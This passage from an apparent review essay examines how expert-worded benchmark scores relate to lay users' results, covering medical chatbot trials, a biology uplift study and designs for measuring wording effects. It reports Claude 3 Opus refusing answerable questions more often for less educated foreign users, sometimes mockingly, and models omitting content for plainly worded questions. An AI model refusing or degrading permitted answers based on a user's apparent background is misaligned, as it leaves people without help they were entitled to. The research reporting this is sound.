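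Participants imagined having the symptoms at home, chose one of the five options, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers), or whatever they would normally use. Most people in this last group, the control group, used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each group provided 600 responses, and each person completed at most two scenarios.

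The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each, with the same two questions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model succeeded alone and the percentage of conversations with participants in which it mentioned at least one condition from the key.

| Model | Right option, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition mentioned to the participant |
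| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 48.8 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 55.5 | 90.8 | 73.2 |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right option in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right option about as often but was better at naming conditions, with a success rate of more than 40% according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. So people using models that could name a relevant condition about 95% of the time did worse at this than people who mostly relied on web searches.

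The scoring explains part of the gap between the models' 95% and the participants' 35%. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was in the answer key, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model might list five.

Plain wording in the participants' answers is a less likely explanation. The scoring program compared spellings and accepted a difference of up to 20% of the characters, so it might have rejected an everyday name for a condition in the answer key. But the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and found only two correct ones that the program had missed.

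### Where the answers were lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenario and in 69% of their conversations with participants. The participants named one in less than 35% of cases. More than half of the total drop therefore came after the conversation, when participants decided what to put in their answers. Even when a model had mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of the participants included one.

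This later loss may have happened because participants found it hard to choose among the conditions the models suggested. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of the suggestions were in the key. Of the conditions that participants named, 39% were in the key, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The participants' vocabulary can't explain the loss, because the model had already reached a relevant condition despite how they described the symptoms. Technical names in the replies might have put some people off, but the trial didn't measure this, so that explanation has less support.

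To understand the earlier loss, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Similarly, people without legal training in *LexPilot* left out facts that decided their cases.

Other conversations went wrong because of the model. In two, it first gave a correct answer, then added incorrect ones when the participant gave more details. In another two, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case. One of these terms was "pre-eclampsia", a complication of pregnancy. Laypeople do use some specialist terms, and this one drew the model away from the symptoms that mattered.

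Wording may have changed GPT-4o's advice in one pair of conversations about the subarachnoid haemorrhage. Both participants described a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Science News, one wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to seek emergency care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. Both descriptions are in plain language, so the replies didn't differ because of a missing specialist term. The first message also included an extra fact, that the headache began suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleeding. With only one reply to each message, chance could also explain the difference.

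Bean and colleagues don't attribute any of the loss to vocabulary, and their design could not have measured its effect. They deliberately chose common conditions whose symptoms they could describe without specialist terms, so the models' 95% is a score on plain wording. No group in the trial saw a version in professional language. The trial is often useful evidence that benchmark scores don't carry over to the public, but it is poor evidence that everyday words are the reason. If anything, it shows that models from 2024 could recognise common illnesses from a complete account in everyday words. The small models that did badly on controlled retellings of medical cases had a different task, which was to pick a single best answer from a more digressive story.

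Most users don't give complete, well-organised accounts. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, describe the case in lay language and keep its messages short. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, which is much better than real people but far below 95%. Accuracy fell when the scenario became a conversation, even with a capable model playing the user. The instructions changed the vocabulary, message length and order of the facts together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

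### Exam scores as predictions

The trial also directly tested whether an expert-worded benchmark predicts users' results. The researchers selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios. For each scenario and model, they compared the model's score on the matching questions with the results of the people who had used that model.

The model's exam score was higher than its users' success rate at naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their success rate at choosing the right option in 26 of the 30. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Model and user scores were also largely uncorrelated, so a model's good score on gallstones questions, for example, did not predict how well its users would do on the gallstones scenario.

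The evidence that exam scores are much higher than users' results is stronger than the evidence that the two are unrelated. There were only ten scenarios, and some exam scores came from very few questions, including six on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, so a moderate correlation could easily have gone unnoticed. The simulated patients did not predict users' results much better. Their success at choosing the right option was weakly related to that of real users, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated.

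All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether users would benefit. A model could help users more by asking about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, but it would get no credit for this on an exam question that already contains all the relevant facts.

### Novices with expert questions

Models helped non-experts much more in a study by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help people with little biology experience complete difficult computer-based tasks. "Dual-use" knowledge has both beneficial and harmful applications, and "uplift" is the help a person gets from a model compared with having only the internet.

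The 57 participants worked on eight sets of tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. They either had access to several leading models of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, or could use only the internet. Ten people without a science background did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between the two conditions. The other 47, who had a science or engineering background and could program, typically did one coding task each.

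Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The researchers describe novices with access as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four task sets that experts attempted. The experts had no access to models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that a novice with a model is generally better than an expert. Some of the novices had experience testing language models, which most people lack.

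The models usually did better alone than when novices used them, as in the Oxford trial. Most novices (83%) tried to verify what the models told them, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. A person who can't judge an answer may replace a correct one with something worse. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, on which novices with models beat the best model alone, but a few participants had found some of its questions posted in full online, and the researchers ended data collection on it early.

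The study provides little evidence about vocabulary because the novices received each task as a written document and could give the expert's wording to a model without understanding it. Someone pursuing their own project would first have to work out what to ask, and might describe the problem vaguely or ask about the wrong thing. They could also learn the right terms from the model over a long session. The study therefore measured how well novices can use answers to expert questions, without testing how well they can ask such questions themselves.

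#### Judging usefulness and risk

The two studies show why a model's score alone can't establish how much it helps people. In both, models did well on their own, but the Oxford participants gained nothing over the control group, while the biology novices gained a lot. One likely reason is that the participants differed in how much they could do without a model. A web search is often enough to identify a common illness, but the biology novices scored only about 5% with one. The studies also used different models, and the biology participants had far more time, so task difficulty is probably not the only reason.

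To find out whether a model makes a harmful project easier for novices, an evaluator needs three results: the model's own score, the novices' score with the model, and their score without it. Tests with expert-written prompts provide only the model's own score. That score may overstate the danger if novices can't ask the right questions or recognise good answers. It may also understate the danger, because real users can consult several models and follow up on unclear replies. The same three results would show how useful a medical chatbot is to the public.

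### Who the user appears to be

A model may give a worse answer because of who seems to be asking, even if the wording of the question causes no difficulty. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) placed a short biography of an imaginary user before multiple-choice questions. They varied the user's education, fluency in English and country of origin but kept the questions the same. The questions came from SciQ and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

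In one experiment, the researchers wrote pairs of user biographies that differed only in education, keeping the language and hobbies as similar as possible. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on SciQ.

| Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
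| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

The biographies hardly affected GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus did slightly worse for the less educated American and much worse for the less educated Iranian. Llama 3 lost accuracy with every biography and did worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. Much of its loss here therefore came from something other than the user's education.

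The details of the biographies mattered. In another experiment, Llama 3 lost no accuracy on SciQ when it was given biographies adapted from those of real PhD students. Its accuracy fell to about 75% with less educated versions of the same people, and GPT-4's fell by two to three points. On TruthfulQA, some biographies raised Llama 3's score. There is good evidence that a description of the user can lower accuracy, particularly for less educated users from abroad, but the experiments used too few invented people to show by how much in general.

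Some of Claude's losses were refusals. It declined to answer 10.9% of the questions when the user was foreign and less educated, compared with 3.6% with no biography. Of its refusals to less educated users, 44% were condescending or mocking. In other refusals, Claude told the user that it couldn't answer confidently given the background they had shared, although it answered the same question correctly for educated users.

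Every user asked the same question in the same words, so vocabulary can't have caused these results. But the experiment suggests another way plain language could lower a score. Models can infer traits such as education from the way someone writes. A model that infers from a plainly worded question that the user is less educated may give a worse answer, even if it interprets "a big head" correctly. Poole-Dayan and colleagues stated the user's traits explicitly, so they did not test this. The models they tested date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

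### Completeness of health answers

An answer can be correct and still leave out something the user needs. Multiple-choice scores can't show such omissions, but *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested for them in free-text answers from five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used English and Chinese versions of 60 low-risk health questions. Some versions were well organised and used accurate medical terms, as a person with high health literacy might write, while others were less technical and less structured. The researchers separately varied whether the phrasing was formal or colloquial.

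The models answered every question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But when the question suggested low health literacy, the answers left out slightly more. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for worse answers. Low-literacy wording worsened the completeness score by 0.10 and the score for practical next steps by 0.08. The difference on an overall measure of missing medical substance was 0.12, and all five models showed a difference in the same direction.

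These effects are small. The best and worst models differed by 0.79 on the overall measure, so a user's choice of model mattered much more than their wording. Colloquial phrasing had no significant effect on completeness and slightly improved the advice on next steps, so an informal tone doesn't seem to be the problem. The low-literacy versions changed both vocabulary and structure, and either could have caused the loss.

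The plainer questions may also have needed less detailed answers. One original question is about how osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone, become active in osteoporosis after the menopause. A plain version might be "Why do bones get weaker after the menopause?" A short answer about hormones would satisfy many people who asked this, but it would lose marks on a checklist written for the original question. Xu and colleagues argue that users need the full medical content to make their own judgements. This is reasonable for warning signs and next steps, but less so for the biology of bone cells.

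The researchers then told the models to keep the medical content the same however the user wrote. This reduced the overall measure of missing substance by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen3.6-Plus, but slightly increased it for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The improvement shows that some models had left out information they could have given. These figures are averages over all the questions, so they don't show that the instruction helped low-literacy users more than others.

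Xu and colleagues also found that models that left out more in the controlled test tended to leave out more when answering 300 real posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. The rank correlations were between 0.71 and 0.87, but they rest on only ten data points, from five models in two languages. A controlled test may therefore help identify which model gives the public more complete answers, even if it can't predict what people will do with those answers.

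### Claims that an expert-worded score can support

If a model hasn't memorised the questions, a high score on expert-worded questions is evidence that it can correctly answer complete, well-posed questions in professional language. This is useful for assessing software that processes professional documents with little human involvement. The score is a weaker guide to how well professionals will do with a model. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with access to a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Knowing the vocabulary evidently doesn't guarantee that a user will get the full benefit of a model.

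A score on expert-worded questions is best read as a rough upper limit on how well non-experts will do with the model. Users in both trials mostly did worse than the model alone, though the biology novices' results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that people can sometimes do better. Showing that a chatbot gives the public expert-level medical advice requires testing it with members of the public who describe the problem in their own words. Showing that it improves their decisions also requires a control group.

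In risk assessment, a high score is a good reason to test novices, because it shows the model has knowledge they might be able to use. A low score is somewhat reassuring, but less so if novices could combine several models or work with them for hours.

Evaluators can't predict a user's result by subtracting a standard amount from a model's score. In the Oxford trial, models working alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, while people using them did so in under 35%, but that gap combines the effects of missing facts, unhelpful replies, ignored advice and a scoring rule that favoured long lists. None of these studies gave a model laypeople's questions in both specialist and plain wording and then measured what the users concluded, so the share of the gap due to vocabulary is unknown.

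## How to measure a wording effect

Most experiments on plain language compare each specialist question with a single plain version. This mixes the effect of everyday words with the effects of lost precision and of rewriting itself. Testing five versions of each question would separate these effects. The table shows the five versions for the child with macrocephaly, without the other symptoms that a real question would list.

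| Version | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Original | "A child has macrocephaly. Which condition is most likely?" |
| Neutral paraphrase | "A young patient has macrocephaly. Which disorder is most likely?" |
| Plain version | "A child has a big head. Which condition is most likely?" |
| Original with an added explanation | "A child has macrocephaly, a head bigger than those of about 98 in 100 children of the same age and sex. Which condition is most likely?" |
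| Plain version with the same explanation | "A child has a big head, bigger than those of about 98 in 100 children of the same age and sex. Which condition is most likely?" |

The plain version changes only the specialist terms, and the neutral paraphrase changes a similar number of other words. Both are then about equally far from any text the model has memorised. People still have to check that every version means the same thing.

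The type of rewording also has to stay constant. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) found that many models are more likely to answer "Yes" when a yes-or-no question seeks agreement, and that replacing a word with its opposite has a particularly strong effect. If a plain version ended with "right?", it would test the effect of seeking agreement as well as the effect of vocabulary.

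The instructions about how to answer must be identical too. Messing (2026) tried five prompts on MMLU in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four of them. The fifth didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many of their replies were incomplete. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the total uncertainty from 2.7% to 70%.

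Answer options are harder to handle than the question. Leaving them in specialist terms, as Bashir did, may reintroduce the vocabulary that the plain version removed, but rewording them can itself change the score. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored models by the probability of each option's text and found that paraphrasing raised this probability almost equally for right and wrong options. The small differences between them still lowered accuracy by 1.9 points in one test and raised it by 4.0 in another. Having the model write its own answer avoids the problem, provided that the grader accepts both everyday and technical names and doesn't know which version of the question the model received.

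### What each comparison shows

The difference in accuracy between the original and the neutral paraphrase is the effect of changing the text at all, including the loss of any memorised wording. The difference between the neutral paraphrase and the plain version is the effect of replacing specialist terms. Part of that effect may come from lost precision. The explanation restores the precision, so comparing the plain version with and without the explanation shows how much precision matters.

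The most direct test of the terms themselves is to compare the two versions that include explanations. Both give the same threshold for head size, but only one contains the word "macrocephaly".

The four views predict different results, at least in their simplest forms.

| Comparison | Models need specialist wording | Common words and explanations help | Familiar wording inflates scores | Wording matters less with mastery |
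| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral paraphrase, compared with original | Same | Same | Lower | Same |
| Plain version, compared with neutral paraphrase | Lower | Higher | Lower if the term held a clue | Same |
| Original with explanation, compared with original | Same | Higher | Same | Same |
| Plain version with explanation, compared with original with explanation | Lower | Higher | Lower if the term held a clue | Same |

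The last column applies only to models that already answer nearly all the questions correctly. Testing that view requires giving the same questions to models of different strengths.

The plain version could lower scores because models need specialist terms or because they have memorised the original wording, so the researcher should include both public questions and newly written ones. If memorised wording inflates scores, the neutral paraphrase should lower them on the public questions but not on the new ones. If models need specialist terms, the plain version should lower scores on both. The researcher needs a separate test for clues inside a term, such as the invented drug names that Mo and colleagues used.

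If an explanation's extra length might matter, a sixth version could add an equally long sentence that contains nothing useful.

### A neutral rephrase in hospital records

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, used a neutral rephrase to separate wording from content. They added notes to 300 hospital records and had language models summarise each patient's stay. The models' summaries were worse when the added notes were AI-written summaries of the record than when they were passages of the same length copied from its human-written notes. Either the AI's style or its choice of content could have caused this. To find out which, they had the same AI rewrite the copied passages in its own words, keeping every finding and its degree of certainty.

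The rewriting made almost no difference. Scores with the rewritten notes were within 0.07 percentage points of scores with the copied notes, on a measure of word overlap with the doctor's own summary. The AI's own summaries lowered scores by a further 0.28 to 0.92 points, depending on how much text the researchers added. The harm therefore came from the summaries' content, but without the rewritten notes for comparison, a reader could easily have blamed the AI's style. The rewritten notes were still clinical prose, so the result is only weak evidence about plain language.

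A second experiment in the same study suggests how to handle long cases, where replacing the terms often means changing whole sentences. To test whether an unsupported diagnosis in a record would reappear in the summary, Liu and colleagues rephrased a passage, added the diagnosis to it, and compared the rephrased passage with and without the diagnosis. A researcher could likewise paraphrase a case and then replace the terms in the paraphrase, so that these two versions differ as little as possible apart from the terms.

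### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 500 questions once in each version, and gets 400 right in the original and 370 in the plain version. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Plain version right | Plain version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original right | 350 | 50 |
| Original wrong | 20 | 80 |

The model lost 50 correct answers and gained 20, so its accuracy fell by 30 in 500, or 6 points. With *b* losses, *c* gains and *n* questions, the standard error of this difference is

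√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(70 − 1.8) / 500 ≈ 0.0165

or 1.65 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 2.8 to 9.2 points.

A researcher who treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would get a standard error of

√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.74 × 0.26/500) ≈ 0.0265

and an interval from about 0.8 to 11.2. That calculation is too pessimistic because it allows for the possibility that one set of questions was harder, when both sets ask the same things. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works just as well for comparing two wordings on the same model.

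McNemar's test uses only the answers that changed. If wording had no effect on average, a change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the 70 changes should split roughly 35 to 35. The test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 30² / 70 ≈ 12.9

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 12.9 or more about three times in 10,000.

The same six-point fall would be much weaker evidence if the model had lost 130 answers and gained 100. The statistic would be only 3.9 and the interval would run from 0.1 to 11.9 points. Researchers should therefore report losses and gains as well as the difference between them. For example, in *FinForesight* (2026), a test of financial forecasting, rephrasing the questions changed between 17% and 24% of the predictions but hardly changed the average scores.

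Now suppose the model gets 385 right in the neutral paraphrase. Three points of the six-point fall then come from rewriting the questions at all, and the other three come from replacing the terms. If the model lost 45 correct answers and gained 30 between the neutral paraphrase and the plain version, the interval for the effect of replacing the terms would run from −0.4 to 6.4 points. Because that interval includes zero, the experiment would show that this plain version lowers the score, but not that the plain words are the cause.

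Miller gives a formula for the number of questions an experiment needs. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect δ at the usual 5% significance level, it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / δ²

where *v* is the variance of the difference between a question's two scores. In this example *v* is about 0.15, so reliably detecting a three-point effect would take about 1,300 questions. Many of the experiments on plain language had far fewer.

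### Several rewrites by several writers

A model can fail on one plain version of a question for reasons unrelated to plainness, such as an ambiguous phrase. With three or more versions of each question, the researcher can see whether the model fails on all of them or only one.

Changing a single word in an instruction can lower one model's performance and raise another's. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models, all now old, with many paraphrases of the instructions for each task. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction lowered one model's performance by an average of 28% and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. In 15 of 25 tasks, the paper found two valid paraphrases under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders.

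An instruction applies to every question in a task, so an odd word in it affects the whole score. When each question has its own rewrite, such oddities partly cancel out. A writer's habits don't, because a writer who tends to be vague will be vague throughout. A simplified version of Messing's analysis shows what this does to the estimate. Its variance is roughly

*H*/*W* + *Q*/*N* + *R*/(*N* × *V*) + *S*/(*N* × *V* × *K*)

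for *N* questions, *W* writers, *V* rewrites of each question and *K* answers to each rewrite. *H* is the variation between writers, *Q* the variation in the effect between questions, *R* the variation between rewrites of the same question, and *S* the randomness in the model's answers.

Only adding writers can reduce the first term. Suppose the effect varies between writers with a standard deviation of two points, and the other terms together give a standard error of 1.65 points, as in the worked example. With one writer, the 95% interval is about ±5.1 points. Ten times as many questions would narrow it only to ±4.1, while four writers with the original 500 questions would narrow it to ±3.8.

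Ignoring variation from the choice of prompt and grader can make large experiments misleading. When Messing ignored it in calculating 95% intervals for comparisons of chatbot answers, the intervals from 2,000 comparisons contained the right value only 78% of the time. Intervals from 100 comparisons contained it more often because they were wider.

The model under test should not be the only one rewording the questions, since it may score higher on its own style. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this by having models paraphrase human-written questions and then answer them. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of seven models, and this ratio rose by about 0.02 in mathematics and 0.006 in language understanding. If the average accuracy were 75%, those gains would be about 1.5 points and half a point. The larger gain would hide half of the three-point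 vocabulary effect in the worked example. They address this by having a randomly chosen model paraphrase each question.

The direction of a wording effect can depend on which model does the rewriting. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared models' rewrites of their own reasoning with rewrites by a shared model, and the effects had opposite signs in 18 of 52 comparisons. The comparisons did not test rewritten questions.

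The choice of writer also affects which questions pass the checks. In *RePro*, 88% of the strongest model's attempts to rewrite GSM8K problems passed an automated proof check, compared with 59% of the weakest model's. If the discarded questions are mostly the hard ones, the remaining test is easier. In a fair comparison, researchers use only the questions for which every version passed, and they report how many they dropped.

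Majurski and Matuszek followed good practice by using three rewriting models and giving every model they tested the same rewritten questions. But they also gave the rewriting models the correct answers, and it is safer to show those only to the people who check the rewrites. At least one writer should also be human, because plain language written by a model may differ from what people write.

### Repeated answers and related questions

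A model can give different answers to the same text, so some of the 70 changes in the worked example may not be caused by the wording. The easiest check is to ask the original questions twice. If 60 answers changed between two identical runs, most of the 70 changes would probably be noise, but we would still need to explain why losses outnumbered gains. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once and acknowledge that they can't separate random variation from the effect of wording.

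Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons of real models, random variation in the answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, pairing alone reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to 8, and pairing with averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4.

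McNemar's test needs a single right or wrong result for each version of a question, so it doesn't apply when a researcher averages the scores of several answers. Instead, the researcher calculates the difference between each question's two average scores, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by √*n*, where *n* is the number of questions, to get the standard error.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. A lower temperature can change the average score. It can also make a model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time answer it correctly every time, so the model looks more certain and the experiment no longer measures the 60% rate.

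Adding rewrites of the same questions provides less evidence than adding new questions. Writing five plain versions of each of 500 questions gives 2,500 comparisons, but a model that doesn't connect "a big head" with macrocephaly may fail all five versions of a question about it. Treating the comparisons as independent could make the confidence interval up to √5, or about 2.2, times too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. Averaging the results for each question's versions before calculating the interval has much the same effect.

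Questions that share a passage or a patient's history need the same treatment. Miller calculated standard errors for real models on a maths test that asks the same questions in several languages, which is much like paraphrasing them. Allowing for the related questions made the standard error 1.9 times as large on that test, and three times as large on a test with many questions about each passage. These figures are for single scores, and the correction for a difference between two wordings may be smaller.

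### Scores near 100%

Plain wording may make questions harder for a strong model without lowering its score much. If the model finds most of the questions easy, it will still get them right when they become slightly harder.

In the worked example, accuracy fell from 80% to 74%, so the odds of a correct answer fell by 29%, from 4 to about 2.8. The same percentage fall in the odds would lower a model's accuracy from 50% to about 42%, but from 98% only to about 97.2%. On 500 questions, the drop from 98% is a loss of about four answers, too few to distinguish from chance. In percentage points, the effect would look about ten times smaller in the stronger model, even though the plain wording had the same effect on the odds.

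The mastery view predicts a small drop when a strong model starts at 98% accuracy, but so does a constant fall in the odds. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs questions that the strong model gets right perhaps 50% to 90% of the time. It also helps to report the change in odds as well as in percentage points.

To show that wording has a negligible effect, the researcher should decide in advance how small an effect would count as negligible, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. A statistically insignificant result isn't enough to show that wording has no effect. If the limit is two percentage points and 14% of answers change, as in the worked example, getting the interval within the limit takes more than 1,300 questions, even when the observed difference is zero.

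### What a benchmark report should state

A benchmark report should describe the register of the questions, for example "exam prose with professional terms and some everyday words". It should also give accuracy for each wording, with the number of questions, the losses and gains, and a paired interval. The table shows an example with two invented models and 500 questions. Model A is from the worked example.

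| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, original | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy, neutral paraphrase | 77.0% | 77.4% |
| Accuracy, plain version | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Answers lost and gained, original to plain | 50 and 20 | 30 and 25 |
| Change in points (95% interval) | −6.0 (−9.2 to −2.8) | −1.0 (−3.9 to +1.9) |

The ranking changes, which someone choosing a model for the public would want to know. But rankings can also change by chance when scores are close. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of change to the prompt altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. The order of the 34 models that Lunardi and colleagues tested barely changed, because those models differed much more in ability.

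A better test is whether wording affects one model more than another. Here the two changes differ by five points, with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 9.4 points if their errors are independent. This is reasonable evidence that plain wording hurts Model A more, but how much more is very uncertain.

How to combine scores from several wordings depends on who chooses the words. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that a developer who writes the instructions for a product should compare models using each model's score on its best wording. Users of a public chatbot choose their own words, so the average score over plain versions and the score on the worst plain version are more useful.

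### The cost

The full design needs 26,000 answers per model, compared with 500 for an ordinary run. Each of the 500 questions has four new versions with three rewrites each, which makes 6,500 texts including the originals, and the model answers each text four times. Checking the rewrites may cost more than running the models, since an expert spending two minutes on each of the 6,000 new texts would need 200 hours. Vocabulary is most likely to matter in the most technical questions, but these are also the hardest to rewrite. Lunardi and colleagues left GPQA out of their study because its difficulty made paraphrasing impractical.

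A smaller experiment could use only the original, the neutral paraphrase and the plain version of each question. Four writers would divide the questions among them and write one rewrite of each kind per question. This needs only 1,000 new texts, which would take about 33 hours to check. It can estimate the average effect of plain wording but can't show which questions are sensitive to it, so a smaller sample of questions should still have several rewrites each.

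Messing recommends a pilot study to find out where the uncertainty comes from before spending the rest of the budget. On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty, so adding questions was the best use of money until all of them had been used. The MMLU prompts varied only in their instructions, however, and rewording the questions themselves could matter more. On a safety test where language models graded the answers, the choice of grader mattered most. Using three prompts and three graders roughly halved the standard error at nine times the original cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repetitions reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

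Each benchmark's rewrites need checking only once. If the benchmark's developers published the checked rewrites, others could test new models on them and pay only for the answers. The developers would have to keep some rewrites private, because published ones could end up in training data, making their wording familiar too.
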